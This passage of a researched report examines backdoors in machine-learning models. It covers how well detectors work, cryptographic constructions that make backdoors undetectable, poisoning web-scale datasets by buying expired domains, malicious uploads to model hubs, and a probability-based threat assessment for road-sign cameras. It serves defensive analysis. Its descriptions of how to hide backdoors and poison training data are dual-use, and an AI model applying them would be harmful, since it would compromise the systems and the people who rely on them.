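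| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.517 → 0.618 | 0.517 → 0.745 |

ArcGen is much better than MNTD on unfamiliar architectures, but its performance is uneven. The paper treats the weak result for EfficientNetB0 on traffic signs as an isolated case, yet this architecture also has the lowest BadNets score on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

ArcGen's performance depends a good deal on the architectures used to train it. After training on MobileNetV2, SENet18 and ResNet18, it reached 0.902 on EfficientNetB0 with traffic signs. Adding a simple convolutional network to the training set lowered this to 0.730. A customer who doesn't know a hosted model's architecture therefore can't tell how far to trust that model's score from ArcGen.

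ArcGen needs only queries to the suspect model, but the defender also has to train many other models. For CIFAR-10, this meant 1,536 models trained on 45% of the dataset's training images. The defender should also know roughly what data the suspect model was trained on. When the defender's models were trained on a different set of ten ImageNet classes than the suspect models, the overall AUC for BadNets fell from 0.836 to 0.761.

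### How far defence results depend on access

The review by Abad and colleagues gives some reason for caution about published results. Over 73% of the 183 defence papers tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), and only about 20% used the full ImageNet. Hardly any addressed an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to evade it.

Abad and colleagues then reran a selection of defences (16 according to their abstract, 15 according to their introduction) against five attacks, in more than 3,000 experiments with MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially between set-ups. On harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the researchers report much weaker results than the original papers did.

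These experiments don't isolate the effect of access, because each defence kept its own assumptions about what the defender has. If a defence that uses the weights does better than one that uses queries, the difference may come from the method rather than the access. Dong and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, since they test Neural Cleanse and B3D, which optimise nearly the same objective, on the same models.

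Nearly 60% of the defences in the review act after training and 33% act during it, so most suit someone who receives a finished model. That person may still lack other things a defence needs. For example, Abad and colleagues assume throughout that the defender has trusted clean images. A hospital buying a diagnostic service may have these, but a small app developer may not.

### A backdoor that queries can't find

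Experiments can show only that a particular detector missed a particular backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result under assumptions from cryptography. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the tester's access to the model, and the attacker is a dishonest supplier in both cases.

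The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

The supplier adds a signature check that runs beside the original model. It treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The check overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In an image, the attacker might hide the signature in small changes to the brightness of some pixels.

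A tester who submits millions of images will practically never find a valid signature. B3D's trial-and-error search wouldn't help either, because an almost correct signature fails just like a random one, so the model's outputs don't show whether the search is getting closer. Anyone who sees a sticker trigger can copy it, but a signature trigger differs from image to image, and studying triggered images doesn't enable anyone other than the attacker to make a new one.

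The proof works for any kind of classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate easily but can't feasibly reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

A tester with access to the weights still can't feasibly find an input that activates the backdoor, but might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide. The structure resembles that of DeepPayload, which has a separate detector beside an intact model. A tester who found such a component could reject the model without learning the trigger.

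Retraining may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that changing any single weight leaves its output the same. The gradient is then zero everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent has no effect on the network. A user could still notice this, or replace some of the layers.

### Hiding a backdoor from full inspection

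Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that classifies an input x into one of two classes, +1 or −1, by calculating

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The method draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never trains them. Training sets only the weights wᵢ.

A dishonest supplier follows this procedure but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. These look like ordinary random numbers, except that each gᵢ multiplied by a secret trigger k gives almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ · x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81, and a trigger that adds 3.5 changes it to −0.81. Because every term in the sum changes sign, the answer does too.

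To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the altered numbers from ordinary random ones. This is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption methods on them.

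The trigger in this construction is easier to steal than a signature. Anyone who obtains the same image with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k, which activates the backdoor on any other image.

The proof doesn't cover ordinary deep vision networks. Their weights also start out random, but training changes them across many layers and may destroy the hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could remain after training. They give a similar construction for another common type of network with one hidden layer. It relies on a different assumption but also uses random features.

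Goldwasser and colleagues write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This means that no efficient detector can catch every possible backdoor. The backdoors attackers usually plant may still be detectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would often leave detectable traces.

### The 2026 implementation

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements the second construction with ordinary Python libraries. In the main experiment, each input had 64 numbers and the trigger changed 10 of them. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

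The trigger at first reversed only 86.9% of answers because the program's settings put the products of gᵢ and k too far from the required halves. Stricter settings raised this to 99.8% or more, while a random fake trigger still reversed about half of the answers. The construction therefore works in practice and needs no special cryptographic software.

The evidence that nobody can detect the backdoor is weaker. Six statistical checks on the weights and answers found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models. Collins and colleagues then tried to rule out that the checks were too weak to detect anything by running them on two clean models. Both models also passed, but that shows only that the checks don't raise false alarms. Showing that the checks can find a backdoor would require running them on a model whose backdoor is known to be detectable.

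The models were also very small. The largest inputs had 128 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The security proof describes what happens as the problem grows, and Collins and colleagues say their results don't show that the sizes they tested are secure. They didn't test a detector that chooses each query based on earlier answers, or whether the backdoor survives further training. They also point out that someone who logs submitted inputs might notice the same change recurring, even if the model shows no sign of a backdoor.

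### Preventing what a tester can't detect

A customer who controls part of the training can prevent the random-features backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the supplier used them and followed the agreed procedure. The proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This approach also requires the customer to specify the procedure, and many customers hire a supplier because they can't.

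A customer with only query access can add random noise to several copies of each image and average the model's outputs. This can disrupt a trigger if the noise is much larger than the trigger. But a supplier who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a larger trigger, and adding more noise eventually makes the model useless on ordinary images.

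## Which kinds of access do real attackers obtain?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers put the poisoned images into the training set themselves or started with a copy of the weights. A real attacker must first obtain that access. The evidence on whether attackers can do so comes from measurements of public datasets, scans of model-sharing websites, and a survey of people who build AI systems.

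### Buying addresses in a public dataset

To avoid problems with storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can exploit this by buying a domain whose owner has let it expire and putting a new image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different images.

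The buyer of an expired domain can't change the labels, which stay in the published list, but he can change the images they describe. If the list says that an address shows Anna, he can put a photograph of someone else in purple sunglasses there, and the dataset will label it "Anna". This gives him the false labels of a dirty-label attack without write access to any label. However, he can use only the labels that belong to expired domains.

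The table shows seven of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined. The share of each dataset that $1,000 would buy is a minimum, and the last column converts it into a number of images.

| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
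| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC3M (captioned pictures) | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M (captioned pictures) | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M (captioned pictures) | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (captioned pictures) | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.02% to 0.79% for the same budget, slightly higher than the range in its table, so the exact shares are uncertain. With a smaller budget of less than $60 a year, an attacker could still control at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. A dataset can be vulnerable as soon as it is released. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

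The expired websites for sale hosted 610 FaceScrub images, more than ten times the 57 that Chen and colleagues needed for a face recognition backdoor triggered by purple sunglasses. But the attacker needs enough images under one name, and the 610 images show whichever celebrities the websites featured.

Buying domains that a dataset links to helps an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

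*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* also tests what an attacker could do by replacing some of a dataset's images, using a separate copy of LAION-400M. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. An attacker can therefore influence a model trained on hundreds of millions of images without changing any captions. The attack targets one picture and has no trigger, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how well a backdoor would work.

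A second attack uses timed edits to Wikipedia. Many datasets rely on official copies of the encyclopedia, which a program makes twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order. An attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when the program will reach an article, and edit it just beforehand. Editors may soon undo the change, but it stays in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles this way, though limits on editing would probably prevent so many changes. The attack mainly threatens language models, although some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia articles.

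### What maintainers have changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download program that discards any image that doesn't match its hash. This check stops split-view poisoning, but it doesn't stop an attacker who posts a poisoned photograph before the maintainer collects it, because the hash then matches the poisoned version.

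The hash check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, so most of the other 1.8 million are probably harmless. A developer who wants as much data as possible therefore has a good reason to leave the check off. Three large datasets released after the attack became public don't include hashes.

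### Has anyone used this access?

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one such domain among those with more than ten images in CC3M, and its new owner used it to show advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M.

The search was better at finding replaced images than subtly altered ones. The researchers had the original CC3M files and could detect any change, but for LAION-400M they had only a numerical summary of each image's content, which a faint trigger such as the checkerboard might barely affect. They also checked the ownership of only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with changed images.

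After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, artists who objected to the use of their work tried to taint image training data by uploading pictures reading "NoAI" to ArtStation, a portfolio site. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on machine learning, cites this protest as evidence that poisoning is no longer just academic conjecture. With only a user account, the artists had the access that a poisoning attacker needs, though they protested openly and planted no backdoor.

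### Hostile files on model hubs

Anyone can upload a model to a public hub such as Hugging Face, and a malicious upload can do harm in two ways. Some file formats can contain code that runs when a user loads the model and may steal passwords or give the attacker control of the computer. A backdoored model does harm only through its outputs, without running hostile code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes malware scanning as a first defence against hostile code only. Formats such as SafeTensors, which store only weights, prevent hostile code from running but can still store backdoored weights.

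Two recent studies measured how common malicious code is by running models and recording what they did to the computer. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 77,974 model files from Hugging Face pages last updated in 2025 and found 23 malicious files, or about one in 3,400. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) tested 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models from that hub.

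Neither study tested for backdoors, and Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions. The 64 malicious uploads therefore show that people put hostile code on hubs, but they can't be used to estimate how many backdoored models the hubs host.

Many of these uploads may not be real attacks. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware, although they count four in their data statement. One of the two was presented as a language model of about 300 megabytes, but its file was 10.2 kilobytes and opened a remote connection to the attacker. It had 108 downloads in the three days before they detected it. The other collected information about the user's computer and sent it out. The word "test" appears in the account name of one and the title of the other, so even these may have been experiments. In an older collection of 84 supposedly malicious models, Ali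 and Case found 16 that did nothing except print text.

However, their method also missed some malicious models. When they ran several other scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked the results by hand, they confirmed eight as malicious, but their system had caught only five of them.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a clear attack from May 2026, in which a page imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. A script supplied with the model installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* gives a figure of 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but reports that HiddenLayer considered it almost certainly inflated. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the model or change it, but did make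 the upload look trustworthy and popular, which anyone distributing a backdoored model would also need to do.

### Suspected backdoors on hubs

The closest case to a backdoored model on a hub involves text. *CLIBE* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors in language models, describes a test of 49 models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month. One, a toxic-comment detector with over 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of the texts written to activate a particular kind of backdoor. The researchers reported the model to Hugging Face but present the backdoor only as a hypothesis. The model may just handle unusual text badly, and nobody has shown that an attacker tampered with it.

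Other sources overstate how well backdoors on model hubs are documented. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, says that real-world evidence now exists and cites a scan of 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face. The scan is evidence of backdoors only if someone has confirmed that the flagged models misbehave when the trigger is present. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, says that such an attack "has already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration that uploaded a language model that gave false answers to a public hub. This shows that such an upload is possible but isn't evidence that criminals are doing it.

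### Insiders and contractors

Someone who prepares a company's training data already has access that an outsider would have to buy. Attack papers often assume a dishonest insider. Chen and colleagues imagine a compromised member of a data collection team, Gu and colleagues a dishonest training company, and Amgain and colleagues a dishonest chip maker. Their experiments show what these people could do, but not how often they do it. Carlini and colleagues instead assume that everyone who maintains a dataset is honest.

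An outsider can also break in and gain an insider's access. *Planting false realities in the AI training pipeline*, by the security company Mitiga, describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in a customer's web application to reach the system that trained the customer's models. Mitiga says the account comes from a real investigation, but it anonymised and generalised the details to protect the customer, so readers can't check the account or tell exactly what the intruder changed.

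### What practitioners say about their own systems

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, conducted from April to July 2023. The survey covered all kinds of AI, not only vision. About three quarters of the participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The table shows what participants said outsiders could access. The rows don't add up to 100%, partly because some participants skipped questions.

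| Part of the system | Outsiders have access | Outsiders have no access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

Query access is therefore far more common than access to the data or the model. But the survey doesn't distinguish between reading training data and changing it. If a company publishes its training set, anyone can read it, but nobody outside the company can alter the copy it trains on. So the share of systems whose training data outsiders can change directly may well be smaller than 6.6%.

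Indirect access is much more common. Among the participants who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, at least 42% took 1% or more of that data from public sources, and 10% took more than 75% of it from them. Such a company may protect its own servers well and still download an image from a domain that an attacker has bought.

Suppliers have even more opportunity to attack. Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. In developing their models, 88.8% used open-source code. These figures measure how many companies depend on a supplier's honesty, but not how many have a dishonest supplier.

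### Where attack papers assume too much

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the assumptions of 32 backdoor papers from an earlier review. The attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data in 20 of those papers and less than 10% in the other 12. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. Their comparison may even understate the problem, because it counts all data from public sources as data an attacker could alter. A company that takes 20% of its images from the web probably gets them from thousands of sites, and an attacker is unlikely to control more than a few.

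This criticism applies less to newer attacks, which need far fewer images. But a small share of the training set can still be a large share of one class, as with the checkerboard on the ImageNet subset. Nothing in the survey suggests that outsiders often control so much of a class. The all-to-X attack requires the whole training set, so it is more plausible for an employee than for someone buying expired domains.

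Query limits can also rule out attacks. Only about 24% of participants allowed outsiders 1,000 or more queries, roughly the minimum for Karmakar and Basu's extraction method, and 36.5% allowed none. Copying a model by querying it is therefore impractical for most of these systems, unless an attacker can get around the limits.

To use a backdoor, the attacker must also be able to show the model a trigger. Only 4.7% of participants said that outsiders could both reach the training data and submit inputs. This figure may be too low for vision systems. Someone who walks past a security camera submits an image to the model without an account or a query interface, but the camera's owner might still answer that outsiders can't submit inputs.

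The survey depends on what practitioners know and are willing to report, so it misses access through channels they haven't noticed. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be higher. The answers are from 2023 and may not describe current practice.

### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a deployed vision model. Li, Hua and colleagues, for example, altered phone apps, but only their own copies.

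If a backdoor works as intended, its victim might never learn about it. For example, if purple sunglasses trigger a backdoor that identifies an intruder as Anna, the system records that Anna entered the building. Even someone who finds a suspicious trigger must show that an attacker planted it, because models trained on clean data can have natural backdoors. A company that proved an attack might prefer not to publish it.

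Some backdoors may be impossible to find by examining the model. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe how a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of deep networks. The backdoored models are statistically so close to honestly trained ones that even someone with all the weights can't reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which isn't the same as forcing a chosen label with a sticker. The attacker must also control the training, so the result is little evidence about poisoning by outsiders.

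A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that few have occurred if attacks are likely to become public. Suppose there had been 20 attacks, each with a 5% chance of being discovered and reported. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 attacks, it would be about 0.6%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows that a lack of reports is better evidence against widespread attacks than against a handful.

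### Overrated or under-observed?

The argument that the threat is overrated is based on what attackers already do with their access. People who upload malicious models to hubs could distribute backdoors, but the confirmed uploads run hostile code instead. This makes sense because a thief can use stolen passwords immediately, while a backdoored classifier is useful only if someone deploys it for a suitable task and the attacker can then show it the trigger. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains for poisoning, although the domains had been for sale for years. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why there are so few known AI security incidents in general.

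Backdoors may be under-observed because the large hub scans looked for, and could find, only hostile code. The lack of backdoored models in their results is therefore almost no evidence that backdoors are rare. Even hostile code often goes unnoticed. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, recognised only 56% of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face was the only major hub with built-in scanners.

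Laboratory results can't settle the disagreement. Wenger and colleagues (2021) write in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* that physical backdoors are a serious real-world threat, not a hypothetical one. Their experiments support the claim that physical objects can work as triggers and defeat some defences, but don't show that anyone outside a laboratory has planted such a backdoor.

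The threat of backdoors from ordinary criminals is probably overrated, because hostile code gives them more for less work. That argument is much weaker for an attacker who wants to get past one particular camera unnoticed. He has a reason to prefer a backdoor to malware that a scanner might catch, and he may need to use it only once. Scans of public model hubs would not detect the attack if he poisoned a company's private data or supplied its model directly.

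## How should knowledge and access enter a threat assessment?

A threat assessment for backdoors should begin with what people can change, because knowing everything about a model isn't enough to plant a backdoor in it. The assessor can list every point where someone could write to the system, identify who can reach each one, and then ask what those people would still need to know. This order can keep a company from spending money to hide an architecture that its most likely attackers don't need to know.

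Suppose a company makes cameras that read road signs for drivers. It buys photographs of signs from contractors, downloads a pretrained network, fine-tunes it on the photographs and installs the result in 100,000 cars. An attacker wants the cameras to read any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign.

The contractors can write to the training data, but they need to know how the company crops its photographs. The network's publisher can write to the starting weights, but needs to guess which layers the company will retrain. A mechanic may be able to replace the model file in a car, but needs to understand the file format. None of these three necessarily needs to know the architecture in advance. A driver can only show signs to the camera, which amounts to query access.

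Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar separation for attacks on machine learning in general in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They want researchers to drop "white-box" and "black-box", describe the attacker's knowledge of each component as perfect, limited or zero, and state whether the attacker can read it or write to it. In their review of 88 security papers, they found one that used "gray-box" for an attacker who knew everything except the training data, while another used "white-box" for the same kind of attacker. They also want threat models to cover the whole system. An attacker who knows a network perfectly but nothing about how the system prepares images has only limited knowledge of the system.

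### What NIST and MITRE ATLAS provide

Two public references can help an assessor make these lists. The first is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test inputs, control of the source code, query access, and a "label limit", meaning the attacker can't choose the labels. It classifies the attacker's knowledge separately, as white-box, gray-box or black-box.

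According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attacker has to plant the backdoor and later show the model a trigger. The assessor therefore also needs to ask whether each suspect could present the trigger. For example, a contractor on another continent may be able to poison the training photographs but need an accomplice to put up the stickers that serve as triggers.

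Their scheme fits some backdoors less well. They call black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker uses only interfaces available to ordinary users, which is true of many adversarial examples but not of backdoors in models with fixed weights. Their list also has no separate entry for hardware. Flipping bits in memory could count as control of the model, but the extra circuits in *HAMLOCK* are outside the model.

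The second reference is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups attackers' techniques under 16 aims, or "tactics", according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. One tactic, described in MITRE's *AI Model Access*, ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the place where its data are collected. Resilient Cyber's *Navigating AI Risks with ATLAS* lists four techniques under this tactic: querying the model, using a product that contains it, reaching its physical environment and having full access to the model.

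This range mixes knowledge with write access, so it is a poor scale for assessing backdoors. MITRE describes model access as a way to gain information, develop attacks and submit inputs, but does not mention altering the model. An assessor therefore has to look for write access elsewhere in the catalogue, for example under "Initial Access", which includes entry through the supply chain.

MITRE ATLAS is more precise about what users can do if they can only submit queries. *AI Model Inference API Access* explains that they can identify the type of model, test an attack and submit misleading inputs. *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* adds that they may be able to copy the model.

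A company cannot learn from either reference how likely an attack on its own system is. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application.

### A chain of probabilities

To estimate that likelihood, the assessor can divide an attack into four steps:

P(success) = P(access) × P(planted | access) × P(survives | planted) × P(works | survives)

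The vertical bar means "given". The terms are the chances that

- the attacker gets enough write access for this particular attack;
- the model then learns or receives the backdoor without losing so much clean accuracy that the company discards it;
- the backdoor survives whatever the company does next, such as fine-tuning, testing and updating;
- the trigger works on a real road.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. An assessor who ignores this can count the same difficulty twice, for example by lowering both of the first two probabilities because the attacker can supply only a few images.

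A published attack success rate can't replace an assessment of every step in the attack, because researchers usually measure it after giving themselves access and planting the backdoor. If they tested on digital images, the rate can also overstate how well the trigger works in the field.

The last term also depends on the rest of the system. If the trigger works in 30% of photographs and the camera takes five photographs of a sign, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, provided the trigger's success in each photograph is independent of the others. It probably isn't, because all five may have the same glare. The car might also require several photographs to agree, or compare the sign with a map, in which case one wrong answer would achieve nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a similar obstacle at Facebook, where a spammer has to get past checks for automation,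 fake accounts and unusual activity before the post reaches a classifier.

The following table applies the chain to the road-sign camera. The inputs are invented for illustration, and each row assumes one person of that kind makes one serious attempt. "Hidden" means the company publishes neither the model's architecture nor its weights.

| Attacker | Gains write access | Plants the backdoor, model known → hidden | Backdoor survives | Trigger works | Overall, known → hidden |
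|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor who supplies photographs | 0.30 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 7.2% → 6.3% |
| Publisher of the downloaded network | 0.05 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.3% → 1.3% |
| Mechanic who replaces the model file | 0.02 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.0% → 1.0% |
| Intruder who flips bits in the car's memory | 0.02 | 0.50 → 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.14% → 0.003% |
| Driver, if the weights stay fixed | 0 | – | – | – | 0% |
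| Driver, if the company retrains on drivers' images | 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45% → 0.38% |

The publisher has a low chance of gaining access because the company has many networks to choose from. The intruder's backdoor has a low chance of surviving because the car reloads the model each time it starts. The driver in the last row has a low chance of planting a backdoor because the company's own staff label the images, which limits him to clean-label poisoning.

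### When hiding the model helps

Hiding the model lowers the contractor's chance of success by one eighth, from 7.2% to 6.3%. Secrecy affects only his chance of planting the backdoor, so the proportion stays the same whatever the other three inputs are, but the absolute reduction depends on them. If his chance of access were 0.60, secrecy would lower his chance of success from 14.4% to 12.6%. If his chance of access were 0.03, the drop would be from 0.72% to 0.63%.

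The next table varies one of the contractor's inputs at a time and holds the others fixed, assuming the model is known. The ranges are also illustrative.

| Input varied | Range | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Gains write access | 0.03–0.60 | 0.7–14.4% |
| Plants the backdoor | 0.40–0.95 | 3.6–8.6% |
| Backdoor survives | 0.10–0.90 | 1.4–13.0% |
| Trigger works | 0.20–0.90 | 2.4–10.8% |

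Access makes the most difference because it is the most uncertain. If vetting by the company lowered contractors' chance of access from 0.30 to 0.10, the result would fall to 2.4%, a much larger improvement than secrecy gives.

Secrecy could matter more if the contractor's trigger suited only some architectures. The checkerboard was much less effective on Transformers trained from scratch than on convolutional networks. If the company secretly used a Transformer and this lowered the chance of planting the backdoor from 0.80 to 0.40, the overall chance would halve to 3.6%. The contractor could compensate by poisoning more photographs, but he would then need more access, which would lower the first term.

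Hiding the architecture makes no difference to the publisher, because he supplied it. But he doesn't know which layers the company will retrain. If keeping that secret lowered the backdoor's chance of surviving retraining from 0.40 to 0.20, his overall chance of success would fall from 1.3% to 0.7%. The mechanic doesn't need to know the model beforehand, because he can read the file once he reaches it.

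The intruder who flips bits needs the exact weights, so hiding them makes his attack fifty times less likely to succeed. But if he could also replace the model file, he would do that instead, with a 1.0% chance of success, and secrecy would gain the company almost nothing. Once a signature check prevents file replacement, flipping bits becomes the best remaining attack on the device, and secrecy lowers the chance of a successful attack on the device from 0.14% to 0.003%. The company would have to keep the weights secret even from people who buy the car, because every car has the same weights.

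The chain still leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating this by comparing the attacker's likely benefit with the resources the attack would require. The defender then combines the likelihood of an attack with its potential damage to get the risk, and decides whether that risk justifies the expense of a countermeasure.

An assessor should estimate the time and skill an attack needs as well as the number of queries or poisoned images, because those counts alone can misrepresent the effort involved. In a 2021 competition to fool phishing detectors, the winning team of two used 320 queries but finished on the last of 42 days, partly because they waited to see what others did. The third-placed entrant used 608 queries but worked alone and finished by day 12.

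### Comparing the routes

The number of cars an attack affects can change the ranking as much as its chance of success does. The contractor's backdoor would be in all 100,000 cars, so a 7.2% chance of success means an average of 7,200 affected cars per attempt. The mechanic's would be in one car, so a 1.0% chance means an average of 0.01. Someone who wants to attack one particular driver may still prefer the mechanic's method.

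The effort ratings in this table are rough judgements that assume the attacker already has access.

| Route | Write access | Knowledge still needed | Effort | Reach | After retraining | Control that blocks or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Enough images of the right class, and sometimes labels | Task, target label and image preparation | Low to moderate | Every copy of the trained model | Returns if the poisoned images are still in the dataset | Vetting sources and checking images |
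| Supplied model | The model before the victim downloads it | Likely task and method of adaptation | Moderate | Everyone who adopts it | Can survive if early layers stay fixed | Training from scratch on trusted data |
| Model file | The file on a device or update server | File format, inputs and outputs | Moderate | One device, or all that receive the update | A clean new file removes it | A signature check that the attacker can't change |
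| Bits in memory | Particular stored bits | Usually exact weights and the positions of weak memory cells | High | One device | Reloading the model removes it | Keeping weights off weak cells, or checking them while the model runs |
| Chip | The chip's design and the model's weights | The weights and how the chip runs them | Very high | Every device with that chip | The circuits remain, but new weights may stop activating them | Independent inspection of chips |
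| Queries, fixed weights | None | Irrelevant | – | None | – | Keeping the weights fixed |
| Queries, later retraining | Submitted images that the operator selects | How the operator selects and labels images | Low per image, but many submissions | Every updated copy | Returns if the images are still in the dataset | Reviewing submissions before training on them |

The effect of retraining depends on where the backdoor came from. Training a new model from scratch on trusted data removes a backdoor that came with the downloaded network. But if the company reuses the poisoned photographs, it plants the contractor's backdoor again, perhaps in an architecture that learns the trigger more readily.

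In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) propose signing each training image together with its label. This reveals later changes to stored data, but a contractor can poison a photograph before the company signs it. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this and note that such an attacker must either make the attack work with correct labels or get into the labelling process, for example by being hired as a labeller. They add that the attacker can affect only new data, so the company can return to an older version. To do so, the company has to suspect that something is wrong and know roughly when it began.

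### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about whether to assume that an attacker knows everything about a system. Those in favour often cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Secrets do leak, as in Raff and colleagues' example of a face recognition service that exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web service. They also note that outsiders can guess some details of a vision system without a leak, because developers so often start from networks trained on ImageNet.

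Defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance can also look stronger than they are. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine adversarial-example defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Some made gradients useless to standard attacks without removing the underlying weakness, and attacks designed to get round this defeated seven of the nine.

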